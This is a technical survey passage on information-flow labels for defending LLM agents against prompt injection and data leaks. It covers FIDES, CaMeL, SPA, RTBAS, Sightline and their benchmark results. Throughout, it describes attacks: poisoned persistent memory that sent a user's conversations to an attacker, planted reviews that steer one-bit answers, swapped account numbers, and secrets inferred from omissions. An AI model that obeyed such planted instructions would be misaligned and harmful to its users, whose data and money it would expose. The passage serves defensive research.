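To keep a 90% chance of a trusted context over 50 reads, the agent could tolerate only about one untrusted document in 475.

These figures are for the end of the task, and earlier actions are more likely to take place in a trusted context. If an agent with p = 5% acts once after each read, an average of 61% of its first 20 actions take place in a trusted context. Over 50 reads, the average falls to 35%.

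In practice, reads are rarely independent. At one extreme, 95% of tasks might involve only trusted documents and 5% only untrusted ones. The chance of a trusted context would then be 0.95 however much the agent read. At the other extreme, every batch of 20 documents might contain exactly one from outside, and every context would be untrusted after a full batch. The outcome depends on how the untrusted documents are spread over tasks, which a company-wide average does not show. An assistant that works through a mailbox is probably closer to the second case, since most people get some outside mail every day.

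The same formula applies to confidentiality if p is the chance that a document excludes the person who is to receive the result.

### Memory carries labels into later tasks

In ADEPT, a user could get a lower high-water mark by starting a new job. A new conversation has the same effect for an agent that forgets everything between conversations. But many agents now have persistent memory. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how this memory fills up with chat logs, documents, tool results and the agent's own observations, which later conversations retrieve.

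If the software drops the labels when it saves a note, an attacker can use memory to remove them. The agent reads an untrusted page, writes a summary and saves it. A digital signature on the note would correctly name the agent as its author but wouldn't show that the content came from the page. Ouyang and Hou treat this as the hard case for any defence of memory. Cai and colleagues describe the equivalent for confidentiality, where an agent saves a secret revenue forecast and puts it in a report three days later. FIDES doesn't link the two events because its labels last for only one run.

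*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on the Memories feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website planted instructions in the stored memories, and the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

The safe alternative is to save the labels with the notes, but then label creep continues after the conversation ends. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). If the session has one label, everything the agent remembers from it becomes untrusted and secret, including the preference. Zou and colleagues regard this as sound but unusable, and propose labeling each remembered item according to the parts of the session that support it.

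The same arithmetic applies to memory. If each conversation involves 20 reads with p = 5% and passes its label to its notes, the notes are trusted with probability 0.36. A new conversation that retrieves notes from three such conversations is trusted with probability 0.36³, or about 0.05, before the agent reads anything else.

*SPA* gives an example in which a user asks the agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number comes back from memory with Monday's untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it, whether an attacker has changed the number or the invoice is genuine.

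In tests of the SPA system on AgentDojo, label checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over two to five requests and keeps memory between them, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The agent lost a little under half of its completed tasks in both cases, so the relative loss was no worse with memory. But the test clears the memory after each task, so labels could not build up over weeks. SPA also labels individual values and hides them from the planner, which protects it from the spread of labels that Zou and colleagues describe.

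### How labels spread in a team of agents

Dividing the reading among several agents should slow label creep, but the agents have to exchange results, and the labels travel with them. If ten agents read five documents each, with p = 5%, each context stays trusted with probability 0.77 before they exchange results, compared with 0.08 for one agent that reads all fifty. Gregory and colleagues studied how labels spread between agents in a simulation of agent teams.

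In a task with m tool calls, the simulation makes each call depend on each earlier one with probability 2/(m + 1), which gives about 18 dependencies among 20 calls. It assigns each call to a random agent and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent becomes sensitive when it makes a sensitive call, or when it receives or forwards data from a sensitive agent. It then stays sensitive until the task ends.

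The agents communicate through one of ten networks. In a mesh, every pair has a direct link. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. A star adds a central agent that forwards all messages, and a hierarchy adds a supervisor and two managers. Five networks have random links. The tenth is the baseline, which has exactly the links the task needs. Loss is the share of calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it, and excess loss is the amount above the baseline's loss.

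Suppose agent A reads a payroll file and B uses the result, while C makes two unrelated calls. With a direct link from A to B, two of the four calls are sensitive and the loss is 50%. If A can reach B only through C, and C forwards the result before making its own calls, all four calls are sensitive and the excess is 50 percentage points. If C makes its own calls first, the excess is zero. Because the order matters, Gregory and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 combinations of call order and delivery order for each task.

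They first varied the size of the task from 4 to 20 calls, with five agents and one sensitive call. Larger tasks had more excess loss in networks that lacked some of the direct links. They then compared the networks at 20 calls. Density, the share of possible links that a network has, had a Spearman correlation of −0.96 with loss, and the average number of steps between two agents had a correlation of up to 0.87. Denser networks therefore almost always had less loss, but a Spearman correlation compares only rankings and doesn't measure how much less. Even the star's excess was only about 5 points with four sensitive calls. The correlations are also based on just nine networks.

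The direction of this result follows from the simulation's rules, because an agent that forwards data can pick up a label but never lose one, so detours can only add to the loss. The size of the excess and the close match with density are findings from running the simulation.

Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can come close to a mesh with fewer links for someone to monitor. In their example, each link exists with probability 0.3, so the network would need 70% fewer links on average. However, the simulation kept drawing networks until it found one that connected all the agents. The five-agent network it used had seven of the ten possible links, so it saved only 30%.

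When ten of the 20 calls were sensitive, the loss fell as the team grew from 5 to 20 agents, because each agent made fewer calls that could inherit a label from its earlier work. The average dropped from four calls per agent to one. Excess loss mostly rose in the ring, the star and the hierarchy, where messages pass through intermediaries. A mesh avoids that problem, but the same growth in team size increases its links from 10 to 190.

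Assigning the sensitive tools to the same agents, rather than at random, also reduced the loss in every network. If one agent handles all the banking data, for example, the others can do unrelated work without picking up the banking label. But excess loss rose in networks missing some direct links, because the baseline improved even more than they did.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that rearranging the agents cannot fully prevent the loss and that systems also need declassification. The first conclusion follows from their assumptions. A sensitive call counts as a loss even if its label goes no further, so if ten of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% however the agents are arranged. The simulation has no way to remove a label. It also doesn't measure how many tasks would fail, because it doesn't run a model.

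The simulation assumes that when the next call doesn't depend on an earlier result, control passes to the agent responsible without any data or label. This probably makes the simulated teams look better than real ones. In a real team, a coordinating agent usually instructs the next agent, and the model generates those instructions from everything in the coordinator's context. Under conservative propagation, a coordinator that has seen one sensitive result would pass its label to every agent it instructs afterwards.

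## Keeping restrictive data out of the agent's context

A coordinator that has never seen a sensitive result doesn't take on that result's label or pass it on, and the same is true of the planner in a single agent. If the software keeps restrictive text out of the planner's context and lets the planner refer to it only by name, the context keeps the label it started with. LIO's sealed values work this way, but in LIO a programmer decides when to open them, while in an agent a language model has to plan around data it can't read.

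### Two models and a fixed program

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them. When the privileged model asks for the latest email, the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the model only the name. The privileged model can then request a summary of $VAR1 and have the controller show the result, $VAR2, to the user, without reading either text.

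Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then pass the answer to the privileged model after checking that it belongs to the set. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

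Researchers at Google DeepMind described another gap when they presented their system, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of their last meeting. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never reads the attacker's text.

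Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL prevents this. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before the system reads any data. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin and permitted readers. The address carries the tag of the notes it came from, so a policy can refuse to send the email or ask the user first. However, someone has to write and maintain these policies, and Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

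### How FIDES hides data

FIDES also keeps data in variables, but only when showing the data would raise the context's label. Suppose the context has label L and a tool returns a result with label a. If a ⊑ L, then L ⊔ a = L, and FIDES adds the result to the context. Otherwise it stores the result with its label and shows the planner only a variable name. It applies this test to each field of the result separately. For example, if the mail server has verified the sender's address, a planner with a trusted context might see who sent an email but only a variable name in place of the text.

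The planner can use variable names as arguments in tool calls, and the software fills in the stored values before it checks the policy. The call gets the context's label, but each argument from a variable keeps its own label. A policy for sending messages can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but accept untrusted text. The basic planner can't support this policy because it has only a single label.

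If the planner needs a variable's contents, it can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to its context and raises the context's label, as unlabel does in LIO. Alternatively, it can query a quarantined model about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the planner's context label and the labels of the variables in the query. The quarantined model works much like a toLabeled block, or a disposable child branch of the agent, because its context disappears once it has answered.

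Separate questions can also keep confidential sources apart. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex unpublished sales figures that Marco isn't allowed to see, and Marco has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both emails in one context, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own. With FIDES's method, a quarantined model could draft the reply from Marco's email alone. The draft would have the label {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could send it.

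### Summarising three emails

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. FIDES can do this in three calls:

```
#emails  := read_emails(3)
#summary := ask_quarantined("Summarise these", #emails)
send_message(colleague, #summary)
```

| Step | Added to the planner's context | Integrity of the context | Integrity of the new variable |
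|---|---|---|---|
| user's request | the request | trusted | |
| read the emails | the name #emails | trusted | untrusted |
| summarise them | the name #summary | trusted | untrusted |
| send the summary | a confirmation | trusted | |

The last call satisfies the trusted-action policy because the planner chose it without reading the emails. The basic planner would make the same call from an untrusted context, and the software would block it.

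The summary remains untrusted. One of the emails could contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model leave something out or return nothing, and the colleague would receive the result. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

This task is *data-independent*, meaning the sequence of tool calls is the same whatever the tools return, and only the arguments change. In a *data-dependent* task, the planner needs a tool's result before it can choose the next call.

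### When the next step depends on hidden text

Suppose the user instead asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email. The planner's choice of tool depends on whether the first item is a meeting to book or a message to forward. If the planner reads the email to find out, its context becomes untrusted and the policy may block either action.

FIDES's design offers a compromise, in which the planner restricts the type of answer that the quarantined model may give. The answer can be yes or no, an item from a fixed list, or free text. The software enforces the type through *constrained decoding*, which prevents the model from generating anything that doesn't fit. The type then becomes part of the label, ordered by how much information an answer can carry:

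yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A label is now a pair of a security label and a type, and the software joins the two parts separately.

A policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer while still refusing to let it act on untrusted free text.

For the to-do list, the planner could use the quarantined model to determine whether the first item requires a meeting, an out-of-office reply or a forwarded email. It would read the short answer, use the quarantined model again to extract the details, and pass them to the right tool in a variable. This only works if the planner can list the possible actions in advance. It has to read the text or involve a person if an item fits none of them.

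### Can an attacker exploit a one-bit answer?

A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction to forward someone's mail, but an attacker may still be able to choose the answer. In one FIDES example, a user asks an agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if its rating is above 4. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the rating is above 4, inspects the answer, "true", and books the room. The hotel's owner could secure such a booking by planting a review that tells the model to answer "true".

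The restriction limits the attacker to outcomes that the user's request allowed. The agent can book this hotel for these dates or not book it, but the attacker can't make it send out passwords. Whether that is safe enough depends on what the agent does after a "yes". A wrong hotel booking is a nuisance if the user can cancel it. But if the user asks the agent to pay an invoice provided it has been approved, an attacker who controls that single bit can make the agent pay an unapproved invoice.

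An attacker gains influence with each additional answer they control, but the label doesn't reflect this. Joining (untrusted, yes/no) with itself gives the same label, so ten answers have the same label as one, although an attacker who controls all ten can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. To limit this influence, a system would have to count the answers as well as join their labels.

A yes-or-no answer can also lead the agent to act on free text. In the developers' meeting example, the planner receives only a yes-or-no answer about whether an email requests a meeting. It then passes the date, time and participants from the same email to the calendar tool in a variable. An attacker who sends the email chooses all of these details, and so controls far more than one bit of the resulting action. A policy that relies on the answer's type has to check the tool call's arguments separately.

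The system in *SPA* makes no exception for short answers. Every action inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition. A hotel booking that depends on an untrusted review is therefore untrusted too, and a tool that requires trusted input rejects it. This closes the loophole but also prevents the agent from making the booking the user asked for.

Accepting the answer is in effect an endorsement, and it is easiest to defend when the source is entitled to decide the question. An agent can rely on a colleague's email to learn whether that colleague wants a meeting, but it shouldn't rely on a supplier's email to learn whether the supplier's invoice has been approved. The tests of FIDES provide no evidence on when to accept an answer, because the tested version omitted constrained decoding.

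### What explicit secrecy leaves open

FIDES's guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, concerns the calls that an agent actually makes in a run. Let g be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two sets of stored data differ only in their secrets, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Because the same g appears on both sides, the definition compares what happens when the agent makes identical calls with different secrets. Under noninterference, the agent would choose its calls again for d₂, and any visible difference between the two sequences would count as a leak.

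Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales report and then sends a client a public newsletter only if sales have fallen. The newsletter comes from the web, so FIDES keeps it in a variable with its own public label, and the text passes the permitted-flow check. Nothing in the newsletter comes from the report, so explicit secrecy holds. But a client who knows the rule can tell from the newsletter's arrival that sales have fallen. If the agent makes n such yes-or-no decisions, the sequence of calls can reveal up to n bits. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

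FIDES's developers accept these leaks so that an agent can still act publicly after it has read a secret. Hiding data makes the weaker guarantee less risky, because a planner that never sees the report can't base its choice of calls on it. In their tests, however, the developers created variables only for untrusted data, so a confidential but trusted report would have gone into the planner's context.

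### Test results for FIDES

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI models from 2024 that are now several generations old. The table shows the share of tasks completed with policy checks on and no attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks they classified as data-independent, which FIDES should ideally be able to complete under their policies.

| Environment | Basic planner, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic planner, o1 | FIDES, o1 | Data-independent tasks |
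|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| office work | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack messaging | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by an average of about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1 across the four environments. It did worse in travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted context, so hiding data helped little. GPT-4o also often handled the variables badly. The gap in travel shrank to 7 points with o1.

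In banking and Slack, the completion rate of FIDES with o1 was close to the share of tasks that are data-independent, so a better model could gain little more there unless the policies changed. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In office work, the gap was about 30 points, probably because the model had difficulty working with variables.

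The GPT-4o scores for FIDES may include some lucky guesses. The developers also tested a planner that could pass variables to tools but could not get any information about their contents. With GPT-4o, it completed 44% of the travel tasks, although none should have been possible without reading hidden data. It sometimes recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings, and AgentDojo also credited some incomplete answers. With o1, the same planner completed only 4%.

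To test security, the developers planted instructions that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The developers did not count attacks that only changed what the agent wrote, such as one that made it recommend a particular sight, which FIDES does not prevent.

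The result also doesn't show that FIDES would have protected Bob's document. For most tools with serious consequences, including the one that sends money, the policy checked whether the planner had chosen the call in a trusted context, but not the labels of the call's arguments. An attacker who got the quarantined model to return a false account number could have redirected a payment that the user had requested. FIDES can check argument labels, but some of the tasks it completed would then have failed.

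### Newer models and policy-aware planning

Kolluri and colleagues later ran FIDES with GPT-5, a newer model, though no longer a current one. FIDES completed 57.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 43.4% for the basic planner with labels. It outperformed the basic planner by 11 to 15 percentage points on all four models they tested, so hiding data remained useful as the models improved.

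FIDES did not always reduce the number of approvals people had to give. When a person could approve blocked calls, FIDES with GPT-5 completed more tasks than the basic planner but needed about as many approvals over the tasks it completed (41.3 versus 40.4). FIDES's planner sometimes inspected variables it didn't need to read, because it had no information about which calls the policy would then block.

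Kolluri and colleagues therefore built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planner its current label and each tool's policy. Before inspecting a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make afterwards. In one task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner wrote that it only had to report information, so it could read the hidden text without losing any access it needed.

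With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without approval and needed only 7.3 approvals when people were available. Some of the reduction in approvals comes from another change that lets the planner request a person's endorsement of hidden data before reading it.

On WASP, where the basic planner with labels had needed approval for every call, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and blocked every attack. It hid the text of strangers' posts but left buttons and menus visible. With o4-mini, it completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 36.1% for an agent without labels, which the planted instructions often confused. However, WASP has only two kinds of legitimate task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading what strangers have written.

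The extra steps make these agents more expensive to run. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, a task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much with FIDES as with the basic planner, depending on the environment, and 3.8 to 10.3 times as much with PRUDENTIA. The highest average was only 6.3 US cents per task, and they had not tried to reduce the cost.

### Planning before reading, across several requests

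SPA extends this approach to agents with persistent memory. Its planner runs once for each request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can call tools, query a quarantined model, retrieve stored results, show output, branch and loop. The software works out the labels for the whole plan in advance and rejects it if any tool call would break the policy, even in a branch that might never run. It doesn't let the planner revise a rejected plan, because an unsafe plan might pass after enough attempts.

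After a plan runs, SPA stores each result with its label and a short description. The planner writes the description before the tools run, so text in the results can't influence it. In the example of Monday's invoice, Tuesday's planner sees only that a stored invoice exists and adds a step to retrieve it. That step retrieves the invoice, with its untrusted label, only when the plan runs, so the invoice doesn't make the new planner's context untrusted.

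*SPA* reports tests with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without them. If missing results count as failures, the rate with label checks falls to 73.4%.

| | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
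| single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| linked requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| linked requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| linked requests, no label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Hiding the stored values lowered the task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points, whereas the label checks lowered it by 27 points on the linked requests. In the tests with single requests, the software rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. SPA applies this requirement to every argument and FIDES's tests mostly did not, so the two systems' completion rates are not directly comparable.

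Nearly all the measured protection came from fixing the plan in advance. Without label checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded on single requests, all in banking, and the checks stopped those four. The remaining 0.2% success rate on linked requests amounts to about two attacks. AgentDojo recorded two travel attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans, so the true rate may be zero.

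These results don't show that label checks are unnecessary, because the attack was mostly an attempt to make the agent call extra tools, which a fixed plan already prevents. It was a poor test of defenses against false account numbers or text that stays in memory until a later request. Labels on stored values should stop those attacks, and *SPA* calls for tests designed around them.

### Use in Microsoft's agent software

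FIDES is now available outside research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers have to turn it on. It can then keep untrusted content in variables, provide a quarantined model, and either block a forbidden call or ask for approval.

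GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, has a simpler experimental version. It keeps a single label for the whole context, like the basic planner, and has built-in policies only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's tool server labels everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read from both can't post publicly. This stops a known attack in which a stranger opened an issue in a public repository and asked the agent to post private data there.

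The same rule blocks a harmless public comment if the agent has already read private code. If someone copies a stranger's text into a private repository, the server labels that text as trusted. Microsoft sees further gains from finer labels, constrained answers and planners that take the policies into account, all of which its researchers had already described in the FIDES and PRUDENTIA papers.

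## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

A single label for the whole context, like the one in GitHub Copilot CLI, does not record whether private code influenced a public comment. *Influence-based propagation* estimates which inputs shaped an output and gives the output only their labels. The agent can then read everything in one context, whereas in FIDES it has to plan around hidden data. But if the system drops the label of an input that did matter, it may leak a secret or act on an attacker's text. Researchers have either run the model again without the inputs in question or measured how often the estimate fails and kept that rate low.

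### Testing a smaller context

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from a finished answer and check whether it would have been nearly as likely without the most restrictive documents. Let C be all the documents in the context and L the join of their labels. For a less restrictive label L′, let C′ be the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than L′. The software may replace L with L′ if

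U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here x is the request, y is the answer and λ is a chosen tolerance. U is the negative of the answer's *perplexity*. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, the small pieces of text it generates. Suppose this mean is 0.8 with all the documents, so the perplexity is 1.25. If the mean falls to 0.7 without the secret documents, the perplexity rises by 0.18 to 1.43, and the public label passes with λ = 0.2. If the mean falls to 0.5, the perplexity rises by 0.75 to 2, and the secret label stays.

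Because perplexity averages over the whole answer, the test can miss a single important word. Suppose each token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, and removing the secret document lowers one token's probability to 0.001. The perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.19, so the public label passes even though one word came from the secret document.

The software therefore runs the model again on C′ alone and returns the new answer with the label L′. It never releases the original answer under that label. The model does not see the secret document in this run, so the new answer can contain the secret word only by a lucky guess. This holds even if an excluded document contains a prompt injection. A wrong estimate makes the answer worse but does not let excluded text into it.

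Unlike a join, the method can also detect when one source confirms another. Suppose a stranger's email and the company's supplier register contain the same account number. The answer is just as likely without the email, so the software can regenerate it from the register alone and label it trusted. This works only if the agent consulted the register before it opened the email, because the result of a later lookup would be untrusted too.

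### The cost of the search

The search starts at the full label and then tries the labels one step less restrictive. It continues below each label that passes and abandons a branch when a label fails. It can end with several labels, none more restrictive than another. For example, if documents A, B and C together support an answer, and so do A and D, the application has to choose between the two sets. Abandoning a branch is safe only if extra documents never make the answer less likely. But irrelevant documents can distract a model, so the search sometimes misses a less restrictive label.

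With only "trusted" and "untrusted" labels, the software needs one test and one rerun. With m labels in a single order, it needs at most m − 1 tests. But if each of n documents has its own unrelated label, there are 2ⁿ possible results, or 16,384 for 14 documents. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 to 64 extra model calls for lattices with four to six levels. Those figures equal 2⁴ and 2⁶, so they fit four to six independent labels but are too high for levels in a single order.

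### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. One dataset contained invented personal records, with 14 documents per question, each with its own label. Another paired trusted and untrusted news articles on the same subject. The last contained 40 short conversations in which an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of these, the trusted result was enough to produce the answer.

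| Dataset | What counts as success | 7-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| personal records, 64 questions | finds exactly the right set of labels | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| news, 647 questions whose label could improve | finds the less restrictive label | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| agent, 20 conversations whose label could improve | finds the less restrictive label | 85% | 95% |

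Asking the model which documents it had used worked much less well. On the personal records, the smaller model gave the right set for 1.6% of questions and the larger one for 12.7%. On the agent conversations, where the models only had to choose between two labels, the figures were 45% and 80%.

On the news questions, about a fifth of the less restrictive labels the search chose left out a document that the correct answer needed. The rerun kept those labels accurate, but its answers could differ from the originals. On the agent conversations where the label could improve, the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did.

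These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For the first two datasets, the software tested the correct answer from the dataset instead of one the model had generated. The best tolerance also differed between datasets, and performance fell sharply when it was too high or too low, so a company would have to tune it on its own data.

### The choice of documents as a channel

The rerun guarantees that the new text depends only on the documents in C′, but the choice of C′ may still depend on the other documents, because the software makes that choice after the model has read all of them.

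Suppose an agent has to post the latest news about a factory and can read both a public press release, which says the factory will stay open, and a secret memo. If the memo also says the factory will stay open, the agent writes "open". The press release supports that answer, so the system removes the secret label and allows the post. If the memo says the factory will close, the agent writes "closing". The press release doesn't support that answer, so the system keeps the secret label and blocks the post. An outsider who knows how the system works can tell from the missing post that the factory will close.

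LIO's early version of toLabeled had the same flaw, because a secret could determine a result's label. If the software can choose among k labels, each choice can reveal up to log₂ k bits. That is up to 1 bit with two labels and up to 14 bits with 14 separately labeled documents, whose labels can combine in 2¹⁴ ways. Actual leaks would usually be smaller, since most secrets don't affect the choice and an outsider may not see which label the software chose.

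Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show that an attacker can deliberately extract secrets from what an agent omits. The attacker lists real and invented facts about a person on a shared page and asks the person's agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are true. The attack revealed 34.7% of the sensitive items when tested on an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, despite a defence that asked the model to look for privacy violations.

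The same channel affects integrity. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, C′ always consists of all the trusted documents. An attacker can then affect whether the software uses the trusted answer but not what that answer contains. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to keep the label from improving. With many labels, an attacker may also influence which of several trusted sets the model receives on the rerun.

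An application that knows the destination in advance can close the channel by giving the model only documents that may go there and always releasing the result. This is secure multi-execution applied to a language model. In the factory example, the agent would post "open" whatever the memo contained, so the post would reveal nothing about the memo but would sometimes be wrong. Influence-based propagation is most useful when nobody yet knows where the answer will go, and in that case the choice of documents depends on what the model has read.

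### Screening and masking in RTBAS

Zhong and colleagues apply the same principle at each step of an agent's work. Before the agent produces its next message, a *screener* marks the parts of the history that the message needs. The software joins their labels into one label ℓ and masks every part whose label does not satisfy ℓ₍part₎ ⊑ ℓ. The model chooses its next tool call based on what remains. If the tool's policy does not allow ℓ, the software asks the user. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and ℓ, so later steps account for what influenced the call.

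One version of the screener prompts another language model to list the relevant parts. The other uses *attention*, the weights with which a model combines information from earlier positions in a text. The agent first writes a preliminary message, and a small open model processes the history and that message. A trained network then uses the small model's attention scores to predict which parts mattered. The network's predictions were correct for 81% of the examples in an offline test.

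Suppose the history contains a private credit card number and a public list of hotels, and the user asks which hotel is closest to the station. If the screener marks only the list as relevant, the software masks the card number and the search stays public. If it wrongly marks the card number too, the user gets an unnecessary request for approval. If the user instead asks the agent to book a room and the screener overlooks the card number, the agent has to attempt the booking without it. Neither mistake lets the number influence a call labelled public. However, the screener reads private text, so the choice of what to mask can still leak information.

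On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy, but it missed one injected instruction in text that carried the user's trusted label. Without attacks, it reduced task completion by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In these tests, the software skipped forbidden calls instead of asking for approval, so completion could be higher with a real user who can approve them. In the Slack environment, completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively, largely because many tasks there require the agent to act on web pages that are correctly labeled untrusted.

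Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks about shopping, payments and flights to test the handling of private data. A system that asked before every call did so unnecessarily in 11 tasks, the language-model screener in 3 and the attention screener in 6. Both screeners failed to ask in 4 tasks where the agent needed private data. RTBAS roughly doubled the running cost of banking tasks, from 1.5 US cents to about 3, and the time, from 4.4 seconds to between 9 and 10.

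### What attention can show

Running a model a second time is expensive and may produce a different answer. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the original output and estimates which inputs shaped it. The paper studies calls to language models in ordinary programs, where the code fills gaps in a prompt with data such as a customer's question or a retrieved document. An input *reaches* the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content, or if that content determines a decision, a selection or the form of the output. This definition follows the looser of the two readings of a spurious label, since it concerns one particular run.

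In the models Xu and colleagues studied, attention is the main way information moves between positions in the text. They proved that if a model's layers move information between positions only through attention, a very small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. They checked the proof by computer. An input that receives strong attention may still not matter. For example, a model may attend to a punctuation mark between two documents and make no use of it.

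Weak attention does not prove that an input is irrelevant either. In one constructed example, the attention to an input is about two billionths, yet a larger change to that input would reverse the output. Similarly, in Fenton's program, a secret has an effect through a branch that does not run. No real example came close to this. In one model, at least 11 of the 1,152 attention heads, which each compute their own weights, gave every input that reached the output a weight of 1% or more.

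Sightline learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that a model used an input. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output, records three statistics for each attention head and combines them into a score. This takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. If the program uses a closed model, an open model can process the text instead with about the same accuracy.

### Choosing how often to miss

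Sightline removes an input's label if the input's score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues take one input that reached the output from each of n groups of related code repositories. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, calculate

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new example comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

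This guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one, but a poor score removes few labels at that miss rate. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on four open models, using programs that Sightline had not seen in training. The methods included *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses the strongest attention scores to find the text that shaped an output, and *GIF* (2026), which measures how much information a small random change to an input would carry into the output. The mathematical results in *GIF* are computer-checked, but they cover only small changes.

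| Method | Evidence | Spurious labels removed at about 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | learned patterns of attention | 43.9–65.6% |
| AttnTrace | strongest attention scores | 21.8–26.8% |
| RTBAS attention screener | attention weighted by its effect on the output | 14.7–29.4% |
| removing one input at a time | fall in the output's probability | 13.2–18.9% |
| GIF, over 32 tokens | effect of small changes | 0.6–12.1% |

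GIF does badly when the model is confident. For example, if an approval letter makes a model answer "yes" with near certainty, slightly changing the letter hardly affects the answer, even though a refusal letter would have reversed it. Removing one input at a time fails if the same content appears twice, because the other copy still supports the answer. Siddiqui and colleagues largely avoid this problem by removing all the documents above a given label together.

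### How much of the creep is spurious?

Only 12–14% of the inputs at these call sites did not reach the output, so even a perfect estimator could remove at most about one label in seven. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found a similar share, 15.4%, among 9,083 pairs of inputs and outputs.

If 130 of 1,000 inputs do not reach the output, Sightline at a 1% miss rate removes between 57 and 85 of the 130 spurious labels and wrongly removes about 9 of the 870 warranted ones. The total number of labels falls by 7–9%, with roughly one wrong removal for every six to ten correct ones.

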